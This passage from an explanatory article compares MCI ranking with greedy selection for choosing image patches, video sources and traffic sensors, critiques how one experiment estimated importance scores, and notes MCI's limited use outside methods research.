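With nine image patches, MCI ranking did as well as greedy selection and about as well as the best possible choice. With 49 patches, greedy selection did slightly better for sets of fewer than 15 patches. MCI ranking chose patches from the centre of the image, where individual patches are most informative. Greedy selection spread its choices out and came close to the maximum value of ν with seven patches. For the video clips, both methods beat random choice, especially when choosing only a few sources.

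MCI ranking had its worst result on the traffic data. Greedy selection had a clear advantage in test accuracy when the number of sensors was small, and MCI ranking did worse than choosing sensors at random. This can happen when the top-ranked sensors all record nearly the same traffic, so a random set covers more of the area. For this reason, Catav and colleagues had warned against using the MCI score to select features.

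The way Cheng and colleagues estimated ν may have made the result worse. They trained each model until its training loss stopped falling and used that final loss. With only 200 training days, a neural network can fit the data closely from almost any one sensor, and they note that nearly every sensor was enough to make the training loss small. The sensors' scores must then have been almost equal, and their order may have reflected mainly how easily the network memorised each one. The accuracy figures are also noisy because the test set had only 173 days.

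The experiment gives good reason to be cautious about choosing sources by their individual scores. Cheng and colleagues skipped MCI's search for contexts, so the experiment doesn't test that step.

### Use outside methods research

A limited search found no study that used MCI to answer a scientific question rather than to test or compare methods. Janssen and colleagues list papers in high-impact journals that use other importance scores (Shapley values, SAGE or permutation importance) to explain observational data. They say that MCI and other methods that evaluate many subsets see limited use because they require so much computation.
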